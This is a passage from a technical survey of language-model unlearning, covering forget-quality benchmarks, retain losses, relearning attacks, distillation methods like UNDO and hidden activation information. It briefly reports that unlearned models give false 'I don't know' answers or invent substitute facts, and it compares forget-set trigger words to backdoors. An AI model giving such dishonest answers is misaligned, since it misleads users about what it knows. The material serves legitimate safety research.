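|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 0.000004 | 0.985 | 0.982 |
| | Reference | 1 | 0.408 | 0.983 |
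| | LEAF-OPD | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 0.007 | 0.933 | 0.914 |
| | Reference | 1 | 0.386 | 0.897 |
| | LEAF-OPD | 0.097 | 0.003 | 0.676 |

LEAF-OPD had the best forget quality of the methods compared, though its score on Llama-2-7B is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper also presents the method's tiny overlap with the forget-set answers as a success, which it is if the goal is only to suppress the answers. But the overlap is about 150 times smaller than the reference model's, so a single forget-set question would usually be enough to tell the two models apart.

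### Plausible answers

A developer who wants plausible answers can train on them directly. Gandikota and colleagues cite a 2024 method called alternate preference optimization, and preference optimization needs only a small change to do this. For a forget-set question $x$ with true answer $y_f$, the developer supplies a plausible wrong answer $y_a$ and marks it as the preferred one:

$$\ell_f=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y_a\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y_f\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

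where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Without the first term inside the brackets this is NPO. The first term gives the model a fluent sentence to move towards.

An alternative answer doesn't determine how probable that answer should be. With one alternative per question, the model learns to call Montenegro a romance writer nearly every time, more often than a reference model that never saw her would. Training on many alternatives sampled from the reference model would come closer, but that requires having the reference model or something like it.

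A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also reveal the forgotten fact in its reasoning. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) compared three replacements for the training text: keeping the reasoning and changing only the answer to "I don't know", deleting the reasoning and refusing at once, and writing coherent reasoning that reaches no conclusion. The paper reports that the third gave the best balance between forgetting and general ability. The inconclusive reasoning is close to an admission of ignorance, and it reads like someone trying and failing to remember.

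*TULIP* gets the unlearned model to give plausible answers without supplying it with any. The method is based on an experiment on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers ran the reference model on a forget-set question and, at one layer, replaced its activations for the last token with the original model's. They then measured how often the reference model correctly predicted each next token of the true answer from the tokens before it. Its accuracy was 61% without the replacement and 100% with it. The reference model had never seen the fact, so the transplanted activations must have contained it, and the later layers only had to turn it into a word. The researchers conclude that unlearning should disrupt the layers that form the answer and leave the later ones alone.

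The layer at which the answer is complete varies a lot between questions. To find it without a reference model, they use the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into token scores to the activations of an earlier layer. They pick the earliest layer from which the right token $t$ stays on top all the way to the end. There they minimise

$$\ell_f=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\langle h, w_t\rangle}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert w_t\rVert}\right)^2\right],$$

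where $h$ is the normalised activation vector at that layer and $w_t$ is the vector the model uses to score token $t$. The loss is zero when the two are at right angles. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, it has a minimum, so training stops pushing once the activations no longer favour the token. A retain loss keeps the activations on other data close to the original's at every layer.

When asked to name the geology author from Karachi, the reference model and the TULIP model both answered "Anaya Jehangir". RMU and SimNPO gave the author's real name, Hina Ameen. NPO and gradient ascent with a retain loss gave garbled versions of it, and a model trained towards refusal said the name was not provided. The match is striking, since hundreds of names would have fitted. It is one example that the researchers chose, though they say TULIP often gives such answers.

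Averaged over three runs on Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP's forget quality was 0.97, 0.89 and 0.72 on the small, middle and large TOFU forget sets. The refusal method, the strongest rival on the two larger sets, scored 0.62, 0.54 and 0.16. On Llama-3.2-3B, however, TULIP scored only 0.16 on the largest set, below the refusal method's 0.37.

TULIP is less convincing on WMDP. It lowered Zephyr's biology accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0% and its MMLU accuracy from 58.9% to 52.8%. Gandikota and colleagues did better on both with the same model, reaching 29.7% and 56.6%. TULIP beat the RMU baseline it was compared against, which scored 45.2% on biology. But that baseline was probably poorly tuned, because the released RMU version of Zephyr scored 30.5% in Gandikota and colleagues' test.

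### The honesty objection

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats an invented name as a defect. In its example, a model unlearned with RMU gave a false description of Vioxx, a painkiller whose maker withdrew it because of heart risks, and a user might believe that description. Gu and colleagues call a response about removed content dishonest in three cases: the model confidently reconstructs the content, it makes up a substitute, or it says it doesn't know but answers differently when asked again. By this standard, the Harry Potter method is dishonest by design, and so is any training on plausible alternatives. Yao and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2023, but Gu and colleagues also measure the problem.

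The main measure is the share of forget-set questions that the model declines to answer, multiplied by the share of those that it still declines when asked again. A model that declines 80 of 100 questions, and 40 of those again, scores 40%. In multiple-choice tests, the researchers added an "I don't know" option, then replaced its text with "I like the weather in California". Models unlearned with gradient ascent often chose the option with either text but stopped when the researchers shuffled the order, so they had learned to choose a position rather than to admit ignorance.

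All nine methods that Gu and colleagues tested had shortcomings. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" produced many refusals, but the model still answered the multiple-choice questions well, so its "I don't know" responses were false. RMU did best overall, and they built on it with ReVa, which further trains an RMU-unlearned model to move its activations on forget-set questions towards a direction associated with refusing. ReVa had the highest score after two rounds of questions, nearly double the second-best, and improved honesty on retained knowledge.

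### What the reference model says

On TOFU, the evidence suggests that a reference model makes up answers. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, its answers had an overlap score of about 0.4 with the true ones, while a stock refusal scores about 0.003. Even if all its other answers had been word for word right, the Llama reference model could have refused at most 59% of the time. The actual refusal rate must be much lower, since the model didn't know the facts. The invented name in TULIP's example, the videographer in Cho and colleagues' test and the book title "The X-Ray of Shadows" are further evidence that reference models make up answers.

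Yoon, Jeung and No found a similar overlap, 0.40, for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model before it had trained on text about any of the authors. That figure is harder to interpret, because a long admission of not knowing that repeats the question would also share words with the answer.

All of these reference models except the last had just been fine-tuned on confident answers about authors. No experiment includes a reference model that had also learned to admit ignorance, as many commercial assistants have.

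Honesty and resemblance therefore conflict on TOFU. The reference model itself would fail Gu and colleagues' test, and ReVa would make an unlearned model less like it. But the conflict comes from the fine-tuning data, not from imitating a model that never learned the content. A developer who dislikes invented answers can train the original model to admit, on any subject, when it doesn't recognise a name. A reference model with the same training would do so too, and an unlearned model that imitates it would be equally honest.

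An unlearned model can be detected if it consistently says "I don't know" about only one subject. Suppose the reference model gives that answer to 70% of questions about unfamiliar authors and guesses at the rest. An unlearned model that gives it every time it is asked about the forgotten author Montenegro has a perfect rejection rate, but the reference model would guess at least once in ten such questions 97% of the time. The unlearned model should instead say "I don't know" as often as it does for authors who don't exist. A developer can measure that rate without training a reference model by asking about a few dozen invented names.

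An admission of ignorance also has to be true. If the original knowledge is still in the weights, "I don't know" is as false as the answer "Anaya Jehangir". "I can't discuss that" is the honest reply, though it reveals to the user that the developer has restricted the subject.

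## Leaving answers to unrelated prompts unchanged

An unlearned model may answer questions about Carmen Montenegro as a reference model would and still be recognisable from its answers about geography. Chen and colleagues' classifiers identified some unlearned models from ordinary chat replies. Most developers try to prevent this with the retain loss, the part of the usual objective that penalises changes outside the forget set. Its two main forms preserve different things.

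### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

The cross-entropy form is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, the average of $-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ over the tokens of each correct answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.

The KL form compares the changed model with the original:

$$\ell_r^{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\sum_v p_{\text{orig}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log\frac{p_{\text{orig}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big],$$

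where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that comes next in the text, while KL divergence depends on the probability of every token that could have come next.

Suppose a question about the capital of Australia has three possible answers, and unlearning another topic changes the model's probabilities as follows.

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Cross-entropy | KL from original |
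|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Unlearned | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.45 |

Both models answer the question correctly, so an accuracy test shows no difference. The unlearned model has a lower cross-entropy loss. But if an observer asks each model the question 20 times, the original has a 96% chance of answering "Sydney" at least once, compared with about 10% for the unlearned model.

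This follows from the gradients with respect to the logit of each token $v$. The cross-entropy gradient is $p_\theta(v)-1$ for the correct token and $p_\theta(v)$ for the others. For Canberra it starts at $0.8-1=-0.2$, so training raises that probability even before unlearning has changed the model. The KL gradient is $p_\theta(v)-p_{\text{orig}}(v)$, which starts at zero and grows only as the model drifts from the original.

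The two losses nearly coincide when the original model already assigns almost all its probability to the retain answers, as on TOFU. They differ for knowledge from pretraining, which a model often has only in part. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget the 1986 Challenger disaster. The original got 27.7% of their retain training questions right. After NPO with training on the retain answers, the model got 76.5%, so it had learned many answers it hadn't known. But on new questions about the same range of topics, it scored 20.8%, compared with the original's 36.0%. Three methods that copy the original's outputs or activations on retain text scored between 32.0% and 37.6%. The forget losses also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of retain losses, but the results follow the pattern one would expect.

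Unlearning can also change an answer's wording. When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "challenger", the original model answered "L", while a model unlearned with another method, PDU, wrote a full sentence ending in "is L". A grader would mark both correct, but a reader could tell them apart immediately.

### The original is a stand-in

Minimizing KL divergence to the original model keeps the unlearned model close to it, but the exact target is the reference model. A developer who has a reference model can match its outputs on the retain set instead, as in Georgiev and colleagues' oracle matching. Otherwise, the developer has to use the original model's outputs.

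The substitution is probably harmless on distant subjects but can be wrong near the removed topic. Suppose a developer wants to remove knowledge of the Challenger disaster, and the retain set includes the question of why NASA launched no space shuttles in 1987. The original model would answer that the disaster had grounded the fleet. A model never trained on text about the disaster wouldn't give that answer, so a KL loss on that question would preserve part of what the developer wants to remove.

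Several extra passes over a few hundred retain texts with cross-entropy move the model away from the reference model, as the jump from 27.7% to 76.5% illustrates. The reference model also learned from the retain data with cross-entropy, but those texts were a small part of a long training run.

### Choosing what to preserve

Both losses protect only what the retain examples cover. Peleg and colleagues therefore built SUITE, a training and test set that defines the boundary between what a model should forget and what it should keep. It covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, they wrote questions about 25 facts. Some questions ask for the fact directly, and others give the fact and ask for the topic. A third kind, used only in the test set, leads to the fact through clues such as "the disaster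 of January 1986".

For the Challenger topic, the retain questions include:

- Sixteen tiers of decreasing closeness. Tier 0 covers the shuttle apart from the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers move on to the Columbia disaster, other space missions and other accidents. Tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test.
- Questions with the same form as a forget question, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres.
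- Questions that share a word with the topic, such as the depth of Challenger Deep.
- General knowledge.

To measure how much the data matters, they also trained the same methods on a narrower set modelled on an older benchmark. This set contained only direct questions about the disaster and retain questions from tiers 1 to 5. In the table, a fact counts as known if the model reveals it in response to any phrasing of any question. The retain score is average accuracy on the retain test questions. Both measures are percentages from the SUITE test.

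| Method | Facts still known, narrow data | Retain score, narrow data | Facts still known, SUITE data | Retain score, SUITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 51.1 | 100 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 16 | 23.8 | 4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 40.8 | 12 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 39.5 | 36 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 46.9 | 100 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 45.7 | 0 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 47.1 | 0 | 50.5 |

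Peleg and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data matters at least as much as the choice of method. Changing the data raised GradDiff's retain score by 21 points, twice the gap between the best and worst methods on SUITE data. They overstate the result when they say that forgetting and retention both improved for every method except RMU, since NPO's retain score fell by a point. The comparison also favours SUITE somewhat, because they chose the settings for the SUITE runs by their SUITE scores and those for the narrow runs by a narrower evaluation. Even with SUITE data, RMU left every fact recoverable by some question.

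Much of the damage did not show up on general benchmarks. After NPO removed all four topics one after another, the Llama model scored 58.2% on MMLU, compared with 58.0% before, but its retain score dropped from 53.2% to 43.3% and its accuracy on tier 0 from 44.0% to 24.0%.

### JensUn++

Peleg and colleagues' own method, JensUn++, uses a relative of KL divergence called the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. It averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint, so it treats both alike and can't exceed $\ln 2$. The retain loss is

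$$\ell_r=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\text{JS}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The first token gets half the total weight, and the remaining tokens share the other half. If the model starts its answer differently, it never reaches the later tokens of the original model's answer, so matching them would not help.

On forget questions the method trains towards a refusal. Half the time the refusal comes straight after the question, and otherwise it follows a random number of words from the true answer, so the model learns to break off even when it has begun to answer. The forget gradient is much larger than the retain gradient early in training, and this reverses later. JensUn++ therefore multiplies the forget loss by the ratio of the two gradients' sizes,

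$$\alpha=\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert+10^{-5}}.$$

It also pairs each retain question with a forget question of the same form, so that the model can't use form alone to decide which to refuse.

After unlearning all four topics, the Llama model could still recall 3% of the facts, and its retain score was 51.6%, close to the original's 53.2%. The largest loss was on tier 0, where accuracy fell from 44.0% to 38.7%. Tier 0 accuracy on a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model fell from 38.7% to 29.3%.

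JensUn++ is much better at leaving unrelated answers unchanged than at resembling a model that never learned the topic. Peleg and colleagues took its refusal from the original model's replies to unanswerable questions, such as one about the currency of the invented country Thalvoria. They then added "Unfortunately," to the start because this made the removed facts harder to recover through further training. An observer who asked about both Thalvoria and the Challenger disaster would presumably get two different refusals.

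### Forget-set words in harmless questions

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, report that a single word from the forget set in an unrelated question can be enough to spoil the answer. In their survey, Shankar and colleagues treat this failure as separate from the return of removed knowledge.

In the Challenger experiments, Peleg and colleagues asked models that had unlearned with the narrow data ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", including which carmaker produces the Challenger. The RMU model produced gibberish for all ten. When they wrote "challenger" with a lowercase c, its answers were fluent, though often wrong. NPO rarely produced gibberish, but two of its answers mentioned the Challenger disaster, though the questions hadn't. PDU and JensUn++ answered all ten fluently.

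Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor attack, in which someone poisons the training data so that a chosen trigger makes the model misbehave. During unlearning, the model repeatedly sees certain words together with a forget loss, and those words become triggers. RMU, for example, applies its random target to every token in the forget text, and nothing in the training shows the model that "Challenger" matters only in connection with the disaster.

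They model the effect as a small random shift $\epsilon$ in the activations, with mean zero and variance $\eta$ in every direction. To a first approximation, the output then changes by a random amount with covariance $\eta J^\top J$, where $J$ measures how strongly the output responds to the activations, so the same word does more harm where the output is more sensitive. Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, adds small random noise to the activations of retain questions during unlearning, so that the model learns to answer correctly despite these shifts. They report that it makes unlearned models considerably more robust without weakening forgetting. The assumption of a small shift fits mild damage better than ten garbled answers out of ten, which look more like the result of a large shift in one fixed direction.

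Someone who doesn't know what a developer removed could look for these trigger words by inserting candidate words into harmless questions and checking whether the quality of the answers changes suddenly. Finding them would reveal both that the model had unlearned something and what the topic was.

### Searching for side effects automatically

Nobody can write a test question for every possible side effect. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use language models to search for them:

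1. They group prompts by subject and collect free-form answers to each prompt from the original and the changed model.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.
3. Another language model scores new answers by how well they fit the hypothesis, without being told which model wrote them.
4. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models. A correction for the number of hypotheses keeps the expected share of false discoveries at 5%.

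As a check, they gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. The procedure recovered the persona in every run, even from prompts about other traits. They then applied it to unlearning, to knowledge editing (which rewrites chosen facts) and to further training on reasoning traces. On a standard set of prompts for detecting stereotypes, it confirmed an average of 37 of 50 hypotheses about the model after knowledge editing, and 25 after reasoning training. A change aimed at a few facts can therefore alter a model's style quite widely.

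These comparisons are with the original model, so they need the same fine-tuning control as the WMDP classifiers. The search also covers only the prompts it starts with, so if none contains the word "Challenger", it can't find how that word affects an RMU model.

### Running the original model unmodified

A gate avoids side effects on most prompts by turning on the intervention only for selected questions. GUARD-IT, introduced in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026), leaves the model's weights unchanged. The provider first sorts the forget set into clusters of similar texts and records the model's average activations for each. GUARD-IT then uses a separate small model to convert each question into a vector and compares that vector with the centre of each cluster. If no similarity reaches a threshold (0.55 in the Llama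 experiments), the original model answers as usual.

If the gate fires, GUARD-IT changes the activations $h$ at a layer about a quarter of the way through the model:

$$h'=(h-\alpha\hat v)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h-\alpha\hat v\rVert}.$$

Here $\hat v$ is the direction towards the matching clusters, with the part they share with the retain set removed, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The fraction restores the activations to their original length, so only their direction changes.

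On TOFU, GUARD-IT's gate fired on about 1% of unrelated inputs, and general usefulness stayed within 0.01 of the original model's in all six Llama configurations. The gate was responsible for this, because when Turani and colleagues applied a single steering vector to every input instead, the 1-billion-parameter model's usefulness dropped to zero. GUARD-IT's forget quality was 0.77 and 0.92 for the two smaller models on the smallest forget set, but about 0.001 for the smallest model on a set five times larger, well below the usual threshold.

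On the other 99% of unrelated inputs, the outputs are identical to the original model's, which no retain loss achieves. But the original model stays in the system, so anyone who has the weights or removes the stored vectors gets all the knowledge back. The vectors need protection because they come from the forget set. Turani and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for models that the provider hosts. The gate also missed 14% of forget questions, which the original model then answered.

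Exact agreement with the old model's answers on unrelated prompts can suggest that a model was unlearned rather than trained without the content. Two separately trained reference models would differ a little on questions about geography, so an observer would notice the exact match, but only if they had kept the old model's answers.

### What a preservation test should measure

A good test would compare whole answers and next-token probabilities, and count any departure from the target, even an improvement in accuracy. If several reference models are available, the normal variation among them sets how much departure is acceptable. Without reference models, the tester has to compare against the original model, using a harmlessly fine-tuned copy as a control.

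The test prompts should vary in how closely they relate to the removed topic, and the developer should not have trained on them. The tester should mark closely related questions whose answers depend on the removed content, since the original model's answers are the wrong standard for those questions.

Averages can also hide the effect of a trigger word. Suppose 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts contain one, and the KL divergence is 5 on those 10 prompts and 0.01 on the rest. The average is only 0.06, and the 95th percentile is 0.01. Prompts with forget-set words therefore need a separate score, reported alongside the score for the same prompts with those words replaced.

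## Matching outputs without removing the knowledge

An unlearned model may still contain the removed content even if it answers questions about that content as a reference model would and answers everything else as it did before. A model that never learned the content would behave the same way, so these answers alone do not prove that the content is gone.

Matching the outputs of a reference model, one that never learned the content, is nearly as good as removing the knowledge when users can only type prompts. If two models give the same probabilities after every possible prompt, no prompt can get more out of one than out of the other. But any test covers only a tiny sample of prompts, and someone with the weights can also read the activations or train the model further. In a *relearning* test, the tester briefly trains the unlearned model on material about the removed content and measures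 how quickly the knowledge comes back. The reference model would learn from this material too, so the tester compares their speeds. If the unlearned model learns faster, that suggests some of the knowledge remained.

### An English-only target

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a different group from the one behind MUSE, tested this inference under very favourable conditions. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text and a billion tokens of Korean. This is the original model, and Korean is what it has to forget. They also trained a reference model of the same design on the English text alone. (They call the original the "reference" and the English-only model the "oracle".)

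Lee and colleagues then trained the original model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text, with KL divergence as the loss. Georgiev and colleagues' oracle matching does much the same for image classifiers, but Lee and colleagues trained for a full pass over the pretraining data, far longer than any ordinary unlearning run. The divergence fell almost to zero, both for the original model and for a randomly initialised control trained to match the English-only model.

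Lee and colleagues then tested relearning by training all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of what the original was pretrained on. They repeated the test at ten learning rates and used each model's fastest recovery. The matched original relearned Korean quickly, while the randomly initialised student learned it about as slowly as its English-only teacher. The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in speed must come from their starting weights.

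The result was the same for arithmetic. The original was a 300-million-parameter model trained on English text mixed with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, both as equations and as word problems. The reference model's training data contained no multiplication or division. The matched original relearned these two operations much faster than the reference model learned them, at every learning rate.

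These models are small and weak (the original model's loss on English was 4.94, a perplexity of about 140), so the experiment can't show how large the gap would be in a commercial model. Korean was also half of the training data, and a developer who removes one author's biography is removing much less. A model can't relearn a biography without reading it again or recovering it from what remains in the weights.

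### Why the knowledge returns quickly

*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) asks when an unlearned model that agrees with a retrained one will go on agreeing after further training. The answer depends on how similar each model's activations are for different pieces of text. Suppose a model's score for some answer is $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ are the activations for text $x$ and $w$ are the weights of the last layer. If the score on text $a$ is too low by $e$, a training step of size $\eta$ changes $w$ by $\eta e\,\phi(a)$, and the score on another text $b$ rises by

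$$\eta\,e\;\phi(a)\cdot\phi(b).$$

Suppose two Korean sentences with the same grammar have a similarity $\phi(a)\cdot\phi(b)$ of 0.9 in the matched original and 0.1 in the English-only model. Training on one sentence then helps with the other nine times as much in the matched original. Before this training, both models may still give the same predictions, because many combinations of $w$ and $\phi$ produce the same scores. The paper proves that when the two models' tables of similarities differ, the same further training can make their predictions differ.

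Some direct evidence suggests that unlearning leaves these similarities largely intact. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations on the same text before and after unlearning, and found hardly any change in the first two-thirds of the layers. In a related experiment without unlearning, *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on one language and then switched them to another, as happens to a child adopted from abroad. These models relearned the first language in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never been trained on it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers, so the models had probably kept a sensitivity to the sounds of the language.

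Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on which parts of the activations unlearning changes. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mostly changed the few dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. Their simplified analysis gives the share of the change along direction $k$ that relearning reverses after $T$ steps as about

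$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1 for a dominant direction and 0.001 for a minor one, 50 steps reverse 99% of the change in the dominant direction and 5% in the minor one.

### Distilling into a damaged copy

If the starting weights are the problem, a developer can start from different ones. Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, then used the pretraining text to distil the result into a randomly initialised model of the same design. They tried GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads forget-set text. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they came from, and a few resisted relearning nearly as well as the reference model.

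The weakest result was RMU on arithmetic. A student can learn whatever its teacher's outputs still reveal, and the RMU teacher had kept 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. The RMU teacher had also kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for MaxEnt.

The developer needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, because only the unlearning step uses them. But distilling into random weights takes as much training as building a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore propose UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student partway between the unlearned model and a random one:

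$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a fresh set of random weights, $\alpha$ sets how much of the unlearned model to replace, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. At $\alpha=0$ the student is the unlearned model, and at $\alpha=\beta=1$ it is a new random one. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.5 and a random draw of 0.2 give $0.4\times0.5+0.06\times0.2=0.212$. Most of the damage at this setting comes from shrinking the weights, and $\beta$ made little difference in most of their tests. Distillation then repairs the student until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

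They measure robustness by where UNDO falls between plain unlearning and a model trained on filtered data:

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where $P$ is performance on the forget set after relearning. If the unlearned model climbs back to 80% on multiplication, the filtered model reaches 40% and the UNDO model 50%, the robustness is 0.75.

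More damage gave more robustness but took more compute. The trade-off was roughly linear on the language task, while arithmetic showed little benefit until $\alpha$ reached about 0.55. At $\alpha=0.6$, recovery took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60–80% of the compute.

That saving may be smaller than it looks, because Lee and colleagues count training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. If running the teacher adds about a third to the compute for each step, as a common rule of thumb suggests, the 60–80% figure becomes roughly 80–107%. The main advantage over filtering the data and retraining is then the smaller labelling job.

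UNDO also makes the student resemble its teacher, which isn't the same as resembling a reference model. MaxEnt raised the original model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 that would come from guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. An English-only model would presumably still favour English tokens when reading Korean. A student that copied MaxEnt's near-even guessing could resist relearning as well as the reference model does, yet its token probabilities would still make the two easy to tell apart.

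### Results on WMDP

Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on real hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about 2 billion parameters. UNDO made the model more resistant to relearning in every configuration, but reduced its general ability. They could distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of its pretraining data, so they had to keep the damage to the weights mild.

| Damage $\alpha$ | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
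|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Gemma's performance dropped to chance at $\alpha=0.6$, the setting that worked on the small models. At $\alpha=0.25$, UNDO had about the same trade-off between robustness and general ability as methods that need much less compute. Lee and colleagues expect a company with its own pretraining data and more compute to do better, which is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

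In a personal post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the paper's first author goes further and doubts that any cheap method can remove knowledge robustly. The author argues that a network doesn't store a capability as a separate part, so removing one means rebuilding structure that supports many others. On this view, lasting removal requires enough damage to the network, but that damage doesn't guarantee it. The author is more hopeful about distillation, because developers already distil large models into smaller ones to save money and could unlearn first at little extra cost.

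### Evidence that cheaper removal can last

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), however, reports that in 50 unlearning runs, further training mostly reversed the forgetting that happened after the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, but the forgetting before that point lasted. This suggests that collateral damage is a sign of fragile unlearning, and that a sufficiently precise method might not need to rebuild the model.

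Xiao and colleagues tested CIR together with their own method, MCU, which removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss. Their test, from earlier work by Deeb and Roger, trains the unlearned model on 80% of the removed facts and then asks it about the other 20%. Because this training doesn't include the answers to those questions, a rise in accuracy on them is evidence that the model had kept the facts. MLP Breaking is a forget loss that pushes some of the model's internal outputs to right angles with their original values. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, in percent, where chance is 25.

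| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

After relearning, a model unlearned with RMU recovers almost all of the unlearned knowledge, while the best combination recovers very little and keeps its general ability. MCU had little effect without CIR. For example, adding MCU to RMU lowered accuracy after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

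This is the best evidence against the claim that lasting removal must take about as much compute as retraining. But it covers facts, whereas Lee and colleagues removed a language and a set of arithmetic skills, which probably depend on much more of the network. Their relearning test also used text from the removed domain and compared each model with one that had never seen that domain. WMDP has no such comparison model, so we don't know whether a model that never learned the content would also score 31.6% after the same training.

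### Information the output layer ignores

Knowledge that an unlearned model has kept can be detected without further training. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2026) shows how the activations can carry information that never reaches the output. A language model multiplies its final activations $R$ by a matrix $W$ to get a logit for every token, then applies a softmax to turn the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do 5, 4 and 3.

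Suppose one activation adds the same amount to every token's logit, and its value is +3 for authors of historical fiction and −3 for everyone else. The activation won't affect any answer about the author Montenegro, but anyone who reads its value can tell that she writes historical fiction.

Their theorem covers directions that are nearly invisible in this way. A direction $v$ is *$\varepsilon$-insensitive* if moving the activations one unit along $v$ changes every logit by the same amount, to within $\varepsilon$. Let $S$ be the sensitive content, $\mu_S$ the average position along $v$ for a given $S$, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the random scatter around it. Mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $Z$ is the next token and $C$ is the text before it, then

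$$I(S;R)\ge\tfrac12\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\mathsf N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S),$$

where $\mathsf N$, the entropy power, equals the variance when $\mu_S$ has a normal distribution. With a variance of 9, $\tau^2=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the activations carry at least 1.15 nats about the content, or about 1.7 yes-or-no answers. The next token reveals at most 0.0009 nats.

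The lower bound holds because reading the position along $v$ amounts to measuring $\mu_S$ with noise of variance $\tau^2$. For the upper bound, take two possible contents, $s$ and $s'$. Once the shared shift drops out, their effects on each logit differ by at most $\varepsilon|\mu_s-\mu_{s'}|$. If no logit moves by more than $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities is at most $\delta^2/2$. Averaging over pairs of contents gives the bound, because the average of $(\mu_s-\mu_{s'})^2$ is twice the variance.

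This proves that hiding is possible, but not that unlearning does it. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't measure $\varepsilon$ in any real model. Their assumption that the scatter is independent of the text also can't hold exactly, because the text completely determines a model's activations. And if $S$ has only finitely many values, such as a list of genres, $\mathsf N(\mu_S)$ is zero and the lower bound is uninformative, even though the information can still be there, as in the Montenegro example.

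### Probing every layer

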